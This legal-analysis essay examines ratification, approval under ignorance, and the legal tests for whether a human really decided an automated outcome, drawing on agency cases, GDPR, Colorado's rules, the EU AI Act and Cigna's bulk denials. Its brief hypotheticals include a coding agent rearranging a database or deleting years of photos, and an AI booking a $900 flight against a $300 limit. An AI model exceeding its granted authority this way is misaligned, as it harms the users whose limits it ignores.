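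Ratification is retroactive, so the law treats the manager as having had authority on the day he placed the order. If chairs have become more expensive since then, the supplier must still deliver at the old price. DeMott compares the owner's position to holding an option, because the owner can watch the market before deciding. Several rules limit this advantage. In the United States the supplier may withdraw at any time before she ratifies, although in England her later ratification would override the withdrawal. Section 4.05 rules out ratification once circumstances have changed in a way that would make it unfair to the supplier. Under section 4.08, if she says she has ratified and the supplier turns away another buyer as a result, a court may stop her from denying that she ratified.

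She must also ratify the whole deal. Under Section 4.07, she cannot keep the chairs and refuse the maintenance contract. If the manager lied about the hotel's finances to get credit, she also takes on the legal consequences of the lie.

A principal who ratifies an agent's act usually gives up any claim against the agent, unless the principal ratified only to avoid a loss. In the Restatement's example, an agent lends his principal's money without permission, and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal treats the loan as valid by filing a claim in the bankruptcy, but this does not release the agent. The same distinction is useful for AI agents. A programmer may discover that a coding agent has rearranged her database, and keep the new arrangement because undoing it would lose a day's orders. Her decision is poor evidence that she approved of the change, since she was only limiting the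 damage.

### When the owner says nothing

If the owner hears about the chairs and does not respond, her silence alone is not assent, according to DeMott, even if she knows all the facts. It can become assent if she has let similar orders stand before and has reason to know that the supplier will take her silence as a yes, or if she keeps the chairs.

Legal systems differ on the default when an owner stays silent. In Germany, the supplier can demand an answer, and an owner who does not reply within two weeks is treated as having refused. In Belgium, a long silence counts as implied ratification. An earlier version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a model code, treated an owner who failed to answer in time as having ratified, but a later version reversed this. The German rule resembles screen B, where nothing happens without a yes, and the abandoned European rule resembles screen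 A.

DeMott traces such disagreements to two aims that can conflict: binding people only to what they have agreed to, and treating others fairly when they have relied on the deal. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, gives less weight to the owner's own agreement. On this view, the assent that the manager gave in the owner's name can justifiably be attributed to her if she knew the material facts and then approved, tried to take advantage of the deal or waited too long to object. An owner who waits too long may never have privately agreed, but her silence binds her because she could have spoken up and other people were waiting, much as when silence counts as accepting an offer.

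Silence can make a company liable for wrongs as well as contracts. The leading example is the Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019). Shyriaa Henderson stopped repaying a student loan. She said debt collectors then called her every 30 to 40 minutes, on a number she had not provided for the loan. American law generally forbids automated calls to a mobile phone without the person's consent.

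United Student Aid Funds (USA Funds) owned the loan but had no contract with the collectors. Its servicing company, Navient, had hired them. In audits in 2000, 2009 and 2010, USA Funds had noted improper collection practices and recommended corrective action. Navient kept using the same collectors, and USA Funds did not object, although it had told Navient to drop collectors who performed badly. USA Funds also kept receiving the repayments.

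Two of the three judges held that a jury could find that USA Funds had ratified the calls by staying silent and keeping the money. They sent the case back without deciding whether it had done so. The court denied USA Funds a rehearing, though the majority amended its opinion, as the law firm Manatt reports.

### Approving without knowing

Under section 4.06, ratification binds a person only if she knows the material facts. In the Connecticut case *Botticello v. Stefanovicz*, as summarized by Casebriefs, a husband leased out a property with an option to buy, although his wife owned half of it and had refused the terms. Receiving the proceeds of such a deal does not ratify it unless the recipient fully knows the circumstances.

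The approval must also be specific. DeMott describes a man whose lawyer settled his car-accident claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The man recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates clients of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer then argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking the payment. A Colorado court declined to conclude this without further investigation, because no document he had signed stated that accepting the payment would ratify the settlement.

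As an exception, a person can ratify without knowing the material facts if she is aware that she doesn't know them and goes ahead anyway. The Ninth Circuit calls this "willful ignorance". Without this exception, people would have a reason never to ask. If the hotel owner tells her manager, "Whatever you signed, I'll stand by it, and don't show me the bill", she has chosen to take the risk that the bill is large.

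People rarely say that they would rather not know, so the Restatement allows a jury to infer it when a person knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, and ratified without investigating. The majority in *Henderson* thought the audits and USA Funds' knowledge of the industry might be enough to support that inference. They also suspected that USA Funds had arranged its dealings with the collectors to stay ignorant.

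Judge Bybee dissented. Tracing a borrower's new phone number and automated dialling are each legal. Only the combination is illegal, and he saw little evidence that USA Funds knew about it. One audit finding concerned an "incorrect phone number", which could simply have been a wrong number. USA Funds had also reported problems to Navient and asked for corrections. Bybee thought the majority had made the company liable for whatever the debt-collection industry did, and he called this strict liability.

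The dissent is right that knowing an industry often breaks the law is weak evidence of a choice to ignore a particular violation. Repeated audit findings of similar problems are better evidence, even when each one is ambiguous. Failing to investigate when a reasonable person would have done so is careless, but it does not by itself prove that the approver knew they lacked the facts and approved anyway. If courts treat it as automatic proof, they treat everyone who approves carelessly as having adopted whatever they let through.

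American courts have not settled how strict to be about ratification. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". A jury would have difficulty finding, on that wording, that a silent company had ratified an act. California's model instruction, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, quotes a 1959 ruling that implied ratification requires knowledge just as express ratification does.

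### A decision and the basis for it

Similar requirements appear well outside contract law. James Praprotnik, an architect working for the city of St. Louis, successfully appealed against a suspension in 1980. Two years later, officials transferred him to a clerical job at another agency, which he eventually lost. He sued the city for violating his constitutional rights, claiming that this was retaliation. Under the relevant law, a city is liable only if its own policy caused the violation, not merely because it employs the wrongdoer.

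In *City of St. Louis v. Praprotnik* (1988), four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a subordinate's decision can become the city's if the senior officials who make policy approve both the decision "and the basis for it". Going along with a decision is not enough, and neither is failing to investigate the reasons behind it, because senior officials may assume that their staff are following the rules. For example, if someone transfers an employee out of revenge but writes "budget cuts" on the form, a senior official who signs it has not made revenge a city policy.

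This distinction applies readily to AI recommendations. If a recommendation comes without its basis, nobody can approve that basis. Herbert, the manager with the biased hiring system, approved April's rejection but not the bias. The distinction helps the benefits officer less, because she knew that the stop was based on a match between the claimant and some earnings, and she could have used page two to test it.

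Justice Brennan agreed with the result but thought the four justices' approach would let cities escape liability for the acts of nearly all the officials who actually make their policies. The four partly answered this by saying that if a series of decisions amounts to a custom that a supervisor must have known about, she can count as having adopted it. So a head of benefits might not be responsible for the reasoning behind one mistaken decision to stop benefits, but that defence would be much harder to make if appeals had revealed the same kind of mix-up every month for a year.

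### What a shareholder vote protects

Company directors have a particular interest in getting informed approval from shareholders. In the Delaware Supreme Court case *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings LLC* (2015), shareholders sued over a merger that most shareholders without a conflict of interest had voted to accept, and lost. After such a vote, judges review the deal under the business judgment rule and generally do not second-guess it.

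The vote has this effect only if it is fully informed and uncoerced. If directors hide troubling facts about their own behaviour that would have mattered to the voters, they lose the protection. The court also quoted an earlier ruling that the board has the burden of proving that the vote met these conditions. (Delaware courts now give "ratification" a narrower meaning than this, but Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* points out how closely the idea resembles a principal's informed consent in agency law.)

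By analogy, a benefits office that defended a stop by pointing to the officer's approval would have to prove that she had both pages and felt free to refuse. Even then, her approval could not weaken the claimant's complaint the way the shareholders' vote weakens theirs, because the claimant had no vote. Shareholders have their own money at stake and can protect it by voting no, so it is odd for them to complain after voting yes with full information.

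### The hostages in Tehran

States can also take on responsibility for what private people have done. Under Article 11 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), conduct that would not otherwise count as the state's becomes its act "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. Support alone is not enough. Because of the words "to the extent", a state can adopt only part of the conduct, which the hotel owner cannot do with her order.

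The best-known case began on 4 November 1979, when militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, reportedly phoned the militants that evening to congratulate them. The International Court of Justice (1980) held that neither the call nor later official approval made the initial attack an act of the Iranian state. But the continuing occupation became Iran's own act once the authorities had officially approved it and decided to keep the hostages.

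Congratulations can have more effect in private law. In one of the Restatement's examples, a used-car salesman defames a competitor on television, and the dealer who employs him ratifies the defamation by congratulating him on the appearance. One reason for the different result is that the salesman already worked for the dealer, while the militants had no official status when they attacked.

The court also declined to apply Iran's approval retroactively, which is more sensible than ratification for assigning blame. Suppose screen A stops the claimant's weekly payments on Monday while the officer is away. On Friday she reads the file, sees the mismatched dates of birth and marks the stop "correct" anyway. Under ratification, the stop would count as authorised from Monday. But she cannot have caused what happened before she saw the file. She deserves blame for the payments he misses from Friday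 on, and for leaving the earlier loss uncorrected.

Iran was still responsible for the first day because it had a treaty duty to protect the embassy, and no police or officials intervened during the roughly three-hour attack. The court could hold Iran responsible for that failure without treating the attack as Iran's own act. Likewise, an officer who is at her desk and lets the deadline pass on screen A has failed in her duty to check the file, whether or not she adopted the stop.

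### Why most AI approvals are not ratification

When the officer clicks "Approve" on screen B, the benefit has not yet stopped, so a lawyer would call her approval authorisation. Authorisation generally requires less knowledge than ratification, which has to be more specific. According to DeMott, a principal can consent in advance to everything an agent does on her behalf, without considering each deal. For example, a hotel owner who tells her manager to buy whatever the hotel needs cannot refuse to pay for the chairs he orders on the grounds that nobody told her how many there would be.

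Authorisation therefore seems unfavourable to anyone who approves an AI agent's actions without reading them, but a stricter rule applies when an agent wants permission to do something that would otherwise be disloyal, such as selling his own goods to the principal. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, he must disclose the material facts he knows or should know, unless the principal has indicated that she already knows them or "does not wish to know them". Her consent must also cover a specific act, or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship.

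The second requirement would be a sensible limit on blanket approvals of AI agents. A user who allows a coding agent to delete files without asking expects it to clear out temporary files. If it deletes ten years of family photographs, she has been careless, but it would be hard to argue that she approved the deletion.

People do sometimes approve an AI's act afterwards, as when a coding agent edits a program and its user accepts the changes. But software is not an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) likewise describes mutual consent between persons or entities. A company can be an agent, but a program is not a legal person and cannot give this consent.

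Suppose a traveller tells an AI system to spend no more than $300 on a flight, and it books one for $900. In strict legal terms, the system is not an agent, so there is nothing to ratify. This may leave her worse off than if a human assistant had overspent, because she could have refused to ratify the assistant's booking. A court that sees the software as her tool may treat the booking as her own act from the moment it was made. Her remedy would then depend on the airline's refund policy or a claim against the software company, rather than on whether she approved.

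Ratification remains possible when a company operates the AI system. If the collectors who called Henderson had used AI voices, the analysis would have been much the same, because the collectors would still have been companies that claimed to act for USA Funds. A claim like that was missing in *Kristensen*, a case about unwanted text messages advertising loans that the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes. The defendants could not have ratified the sending of the messages because the sender was neither their agent nor pretending to be. A bank that benefits from a marketing company's AI agent might likewise avoid liability for ratifying the agent's acts if the agent never claims to act for the bank.

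The officer also differs from the hotel owner because the system acts on behalf of the benefits office, as she does, and not on behalf of her. If her approval gives legal authority to anything, it does so in the office's name. The law of agency can therefore help the claimant decide whether to sue the office, but it was not meant to determine what the officer deserves.

Even a principal can be legally bound by an act without being to blame for it. The owner who ratifies the order owes the supplier $20,000, but that is no reason to blame her. If she ratified it to be fair to the supplier, she has shown a good attitude. Liability and blame are harder to separate when she ratifies a wrong, since American courts may then make an employer pay punitive damages for what an employee did. A person who knowingly approves a wrong has usually shown a bad attitude as well as taken on a liability.

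### The officer who knows she has not looked

Despite these differences, the rule on knowing ignorance helps assess the officer's main defence. She approved the stop without reading page two and says she did not know that the earnings belonged to another man. Whether this excuses her depends on how aware she was that she lacked information.

| What the officer knew when she clicked | Did she accept the risk? |
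|---|---|
| She knew that page two might show whether the match was right, and skipped it | Yes |
| She had seen two name mix-ups that month, but says she didn't think of them | Probably, since the earlier cases would have led a reasonable person to look |
| The screen said "date of birth checked", and she had no reason to doubt it | No, because she thought she had the relevant fact |
| Someone had removed page two, and the file looked complete | No |

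In the first case, her ignorance does not excuse her. She did not adopt the mistake, because she didn't know about it, but she accepted the risk of one. She is therefore less culpable than an officer who saw the mismatched dates and approved anyway, and more culpable than the officers in the last two rows.

This applies only to facts that a person was supposed to find out and knew she had not. Otherwise it would apply to everyone, since people always know that there are facts they have not checked. The officer's job includes checking the match but not whether the claimant's bank has made an error, so only her not having checked the match matters here.

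Approval fatigue makes this harder to apply. By her 200th file, she may click without thinking about page two, so she is not aware of her ignorance. On Zimmerman's view, she would then be blameless unless her lapse results from an earlier choice she knew was wrong. There often is such a choice, because officers don't usually stop opening page two suddenly and by accident. At some point she may have noticed that she was skipping it, known that she shouldn't, and carried on because nothing had gone wrong.

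Accepting a risk also does not mean accepting every possible outcome. An officer who skips page two accepts the risk of ordinary errors, such as a wrong name or an out-of-date wage record. If a hacker had altered the system to cut off everyone who had complained about the office, her click would hardly make her a party to that, even though reading page two might have exposed it.

In commercial cases, the person who takes the risk usually pays if it goes wrong. The hotel owner who refuses to look at the bill must still pay it. But when the officer takes the risk, the claimant bears the loss, so he has a better reason to demand an explanation from her.

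Her ignorance must also be her own choice. An officer with far more files than she has time to read knows that she is approving most of them unread, but she can only warn her manager or refuse to approve what she has not read, and she may lose her job for either. The manager who set her quota, knowing that nobody could meet it and still read page two, has more clearly chosen to leave the office ignorant.

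## Legal tests for whether a human really decided

If the claimant complains, the office that set the impossible quota can still point to the officer's name in the log. Long before AI, courts heard this kind of defence from organisations whose nominal decision-makers had barely looked at the matter. This defence matters more under recent laws on automated decisions, because many of their protections apply only if no human really decided.

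### Signing without looking

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum charges for the agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law entitled the agents to a full hearing. They said the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that an order made that way would be invalid. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." Subordinates could still collect and summarise the evidence, as long as the Secretary considered it before he decided.

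This rule proved hard to enforce, because the people affected can seldom find out whether an official considered the evidence, as it requires. The Secretary later testified that he had read parts of the record to get the gist, but the Supreme Court struck down his order in 1938 on the separate ground that the agents had no fair chance to answer the government's case. When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court said he should not have been questioned about how he reached his decision. American courts still rarely allow such questions unless there is strong evidence of bad faith or the official left no adequate record of the reasons.

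Courts have examined company directors more closely. In September 1980 the board of Trans Union, a railcar lessor, agreed to sell the company for $55 a share after a meeting of about two hours. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had suggested the price and presented the deal in 20 minutes. The directors had no valuation study and had not read the agreement. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent.

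Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. The court refused to extend this protection to Van Gorkom's talk, because he had not seen the agreement he was describing and knew little about its main terms. It also held that the directors had a duty to question him, and they had not asked how he arrived at $55 a share. An approver who receives an AI recommendation without reasons is in much the same position. The directors' best argument was that the price was far above the market price of about $38, and two of the five judges thought that such experienced people knew the company well enough to decide quickly. Their view is a good reason not to judge a decision by its length alone. But directors can know a business well without knowing its value, and these directors had not tried to find out what the company was worth.

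The ruling alarmed directors, and in 1986 Delaware allowed companies to exempt them from paying damages for carelessness. Directors still have a duty to be informed, but they now seldom have to pay for breaching it.

### When the recommendation is biased

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented the time he spent on military duty. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had broken its terms. Linda Buck, the hospital's head of human resources, relied on this report, looked through his personnel file and fired him. Staub told her that the warning came from his supervisor's hostility, but she did not investigate.

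In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), nobody accused Buck, the executive who fired Staub, of prejudice against reservists. The Supreme Court held that an employer can still be liable if a biased supervisor meant to get the employee fired and the supervisor's act was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the firing. An independent investigation does not automatically protect the employer. If the investigator takes the biased report into account, the employer has to show that the firing was justified without it.

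This is the best of the older cases for thinking about AI recommendations because it shows why a second look may achieve little. Buck opened the file, but the supervisors had helped to fill it. Likewise, the benefits officer who reads only page one checks the recommendation against the same earnings figures that caused the system's error. Page two allows an independent check because it did not come from the faulty match.

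The analogy fails on intention, because Staub's supervisors wanted to harm him and software has no such aim. April, the applicant whom a biased hiring system rejected, would probably need to rely on different rules, such as those against practices that disadvantage a group without good reason, regardless of intent.

### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person explicitly consents. Safeguards still apply to these decisions. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they must include a chance to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

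The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process. The European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) say that an organisation cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement. The review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

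The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in 2023 to the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their part in the decisions had been much more than symbolic. Uber lost on this point because it could not show what the reviewers had contributed.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the refusal properly, since SCHUFA would not count as having decided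 and the bank did not know how it had calculated the score.

The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on the score to meet the test. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. That is good evidence of reliance, but careful loan officers who ignored an accurate score would also agree with it most of the time. To distinguish reliance from independent agreement, one would have to know what else the loan officers looked at.

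If officers at the benefits office nearly always approve the system's recommendation, that recommendation might itself count as the decision under the ruling. The argument is weaker than in *SCHUFA*, because the same office runs the system and employs the officers, so it cannot claim that someone else must provide the explanation.

### Britain: meaningful involvement and the duty to inquire

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by automated means alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The new Article 22C, in force since February 2026, requires organisations to tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

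These safeguards apply only where there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing a decision must consider how far it was reached through profiling. Ministers can add detail by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, has long advised that reviewers should weigh a recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and should be able to go against it.

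Like the GDPR, these rules give an office an incentive to describe its officers' work less honestly, unless somebody checks how they work. The office owes the claimant the Article 22C safeguards if it admits that its officers approve stops without reading them, but it can say it owes him none if it describes the same clicks as decisions by its staff.

British public bodies also have a duty to inquire, whether or not they use a computer. It comes from a dispute in 1976, when the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead. The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock said a court should consider whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

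Courts apply this duty leniently. A public body can normally choose how much to investigate, and judges intervene only if no reasonable body would have stopped investigating when it did. But an officer's decision to cut off a man's income would be hard to defend if the officer had the whole file and didn't turn the page. It would not help the office to say that the date of birth was somewhere in its records. In a 2005 case about a ban on a herbal remedy, the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a minister automatically knows whatever the department's civil servants know.

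A breach of the *Tameside* duty can make a decision unlawful, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame. Most benefits claimants would never need to argue such a breach, because they can appeal to a tribunal that looks at their entitlement afresh.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

European law focuses mostly on what the human did, while Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, focuses on what the technology did. The Colorado law covers fields such as employment, lending, insurance and public benefits. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), it applies if a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

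California's rules start on the same day but work more like Europe's. They cover a system only if a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Suppose a bank employee studies a loan application carefully and lets an AI score settle a close case. Colorado's law would apply because the score changed the result, but California's rules would not, because she was properly involved.

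It is hard for an outsider to prove that a score changed anything. Colorado's attorney general dealt with this in rules adopted on November 19, 2026, which Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes and discusses. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the organisation reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The organisation can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided, including evidence that they:

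- independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the expertise to carry out their own review
- reached a decision that went against the output.

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at each candidate's AI score but also reviews work samples and conducts interviews. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but evidence of the review will probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without further review has no such evidence.

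Businesses objected to the idea while it was still a draft. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* describes an August version in which the presumption applied only if the output was also consistent with the final outcome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confused correlation with causation, because the presumption would also apply when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool. Crenshaw also argued that this would give employers less reason to pay for human review.

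Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence, but a presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence. The employer knows what the reviewer opened and how many other files were waiting, neither of which a rejected candidate can know. The adopted rule also treats disagreement more sensibly, since a decision against the output now helps rebut the presumption. The drawback is that careful employers must keep records to prove they were careful. If Byte Back (2026) is right about which of the two proposed standards would be easier to satisfy, the state at least chose the gentler one.

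If the benefits office were in Colorado, the presumption would cover screens B and C, where the officer sees the recommendation before she chooses. It should not apply to screen D, where she records her decision first, unless she can change her answer later. The wording does not cover screen A if the officer never opens the case, because nobody has reviewed the output. But the office hardly needs a presumption to show that a recommendation that took effect by itself influenced the result.

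Whether the organisation rebuts the presumption determines whether it owes the person an explanation and certain rights, not whether the decision was fair or discriminatory. One of these rights is a human review after a bad outcome, to the extent "commercially reasonable". The organisation must finish that review within 45 days, and Staney reports that AI "may not assist" in it. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) adds that the rules specify when a company can decline a request.

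The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) shows how much a state might demand of this second reviewer. Wherever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the organisation had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The organisation also had to keep timestamps, a list of the available evidence and a written justification. Where possible, it had to suspend the adverse outcome during the review, so a man in the claimant's position might have kept his income.

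Yet under the same draft, some very limited reviews were enough. In one example, a shop's system rejects a customer's credit card application. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, but does not have to look at the underlying evidence. That is reasonable if the shop's rule is a fixed cut-off. Such a review would not help someone whose score was low because of another person's debts.

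For now, the Colorado law has little force. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and organisations get 60 days to fix a violation. Staney also reports that a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It regulates the system's design rather than testing whether a human decided a particular case. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

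Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

An office could comply fully with these requirements and still have an officer who doesn't turn to page two. She can override the system, as Article 14 requires. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, sees a gap between this power and working life, where someone who uses it may be penalized. The burden that overruling places on an officer suggests McClune has a point. Article 26's duty to support overseers could be read as covering this problem, but neither article specifies what should happen to someone whose override turns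 out badly.

These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Claims denied in bulk

American health insurers are the hardest case for all these tests because a qualified doctor with full authority does sign the decision. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in 2023, describes how Cigna used a program called PxDx to check whether each patient's test or treatment was on the company's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening a patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials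 took ten seconds.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with about 5,000 hours if they had spent a minute on each claim.

Cigna disputed this account, saying that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it helped to pay doctors faster, and that the patients had already been treated. A better defence is that some coverage rules depend only on the diagnosis and the procedure, so a doctor who has thought hard about such a rule learns nothing more from each patient's file. She could be like an officer who tests the system on old cases and then skips page two in the kinds of case where it made no difference. But then the human judgement lies in the rule, and the insurer should say so instead of presenting each of the 300,000 signatures as a separate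 medical decision.

The defence also fails when the right answer depends on the patient. A vitamin D test may be pointless for most people with a given diagnosis but necessary for one whose earlier results were alarming. Because the program compares codes, it cannot distinguish these patients, and neither can a doctor who never opens the file.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023, arguing that software had determined whether their care was medically necessary, although their insurance plans said a medical director would do so. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. A similar case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long elderly patients will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says the program guides its staff and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a judge in Minnesota dismissed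 several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but kept those based on the insurer's own documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

Both judges had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so neither ruling established how the insurers' doctors worked. The rulings do show that a promise can be easier to enforce than a general duty to think. If an insurer tells customers that a physician will decide, a court can treat that as a term of the contract and consider whether signing off in 1.2 seconds fulfils it.

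Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed physician or other competent professional, not an AI tool, make any decision to deny health-insurance coverage based on medical necessity. The law sets no minimum time for the review. Colorado also has a law on AI in health-insurance decisions, which the National Law Review lists as taking effect in January 2027.

### Information, time, authority and disagreement

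The tests overlap a good deal, but they look for different evidence.

| Test | Information | Time | Authority to disagree | Record of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Morgan* | Must consider the evidence, if only in summary | Not examined | Taken for granted | Courts seldom question the official |
| *Van Gorkom* | Must learn what is reasonably available | A short meeting counted against the directors | Taken for granted | Not examined |
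| *Staub* | Reasons must hold up without the biased report | Not examined | Not enough to protect the employer | Not examined |
| GDPR guidelines | All relevant data | Not a separate factor | Required, with competence | Organisations should record how humans take part |
| *Tameside* | Reasonable steps to obtain it | Not a separate factor | Not examined | Not examined |
| Colorado's presumption | Substantial information besides the output | The time reasonably necessary | Required for an independent review | A contrary decision helps to rebut |
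| AI Act, Article 14 | Must be able to understand the output | Not specified | Must be able to override | Not required by this article |

Authority is the easiest requirement to meet and the weakest evidence that a human really decided. Cigna's doctors had it, as did Buck and the Trans Union directors. A reviewer cannot really decide without authority, but an organisation can grant it in one line of a job description and then leave the reviewer no time to use it.

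Time spent on a decision is better evidence, but it can only show that a review did not happen. Nobody can assess a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so that figure rules out an individual review. An average of four minutes would not prove that one took place, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Few of the tests mention time, which is odd because employers already log it and quotas reduce it.

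A reviewer can reverse a decision as thoughtlessly as she can confirm it, so a reversal does not prove that she reviewed the case meaningfully, although Colorado's August draft said that a full reversal indicates a meaningful review. Overrides are easy to count, and if they become the accepted proof of independence, managers may ask for a few each month. A record without any overrides is suspicious only if the system makes mistakes that a careful reader would notice. If independent checks show that two recommendations in 100 are wrong, an officer who has approved 5,000 in a row has missed about 100 errors.

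Information is the criterion that comes closest to what matters. The officer had the authority to refuse and, on these facts, the time to read two pages, so a test of only authority and time would count her click as a decision. She fails a test that also covers what she actually considered. The GDPR guidelines, Colorado's rule and *Van Gorkom* all cover this, and under *Van Gorkom* it would count against her that the missing fact was one page away.

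## The responsibility of those who set the default

Legal tests of human review focus on the person who signed, in this case the benefits officer. But her manager chose the default on her screen, and a developer put the date of birth on page two. If the claimant's sister asks the manager and the developer to explain, they can reply that the screen had to have some default and some layout.

### The inevitability argument

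Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, gave this reply its best-known form. They imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She has to put it in some order. She could choose the order that is best for her customers, choose one at random, or try to make them as obese as possible. Almost everyone would advise the first.

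Pension plans have the same structure, because new employees must start either in the plan or out of it. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, automatic enrolment raised initial participation from 49% to 86%. Being out of the plan isn't a natural starting point, so an employer who enrols people automatically interferes no more than one who doesn't. Forcing everyone to choose isn't neutral either, Thaler and Sunstein add, because it is also a design, and many employees would rather not have to choose.

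This argument covers only part of what the benefits office did. Something must happen to the claimant's payments if nobody acts, so the manager had to decide whether they would stop or continue. But nobody has to tick a box in advance. On screen C all the boxes are empty, and the payments continue while the case waits. The manager cannot defend a pre-selected "Approve" by saying that some option had to be pre-selected.

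A default can be a bad one even when having some default is unavoidable. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, describes a hypothetical country that presumes voters support the incumbent leader unless they say otherwise. Every electoral system needs some rule for people who don't vote, but that doesn't justify this rule. Thaler and Sunstein themselves want planners to avoid "random, arbitrary, or harmful effects". One of the methods they suggest for planners who don't know which default is best is to pick the one that the fewest people opt out of. That is reasonable for pensions, because employees who dislike the default can leave it. It would be a poor test for the benefits office, where claimants can't opt out and officers rarely override recommendations they haven't read.

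Some critics accept that every arrangement influences people but see a moral difference between leaving an arrangement alone and designing one to steer them. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, reply that this difference nearly disappears when the person in charge can predict the effects of both. In their example, a cafeteria's staff accidentally produce a layout that steers customers, and a new manager foresees its effects and happily keeps it. He controls those effects as much as if he had designed the layout. He isn't at fault for influencing customers, since any layout would, but he is responsible for keeping this one.

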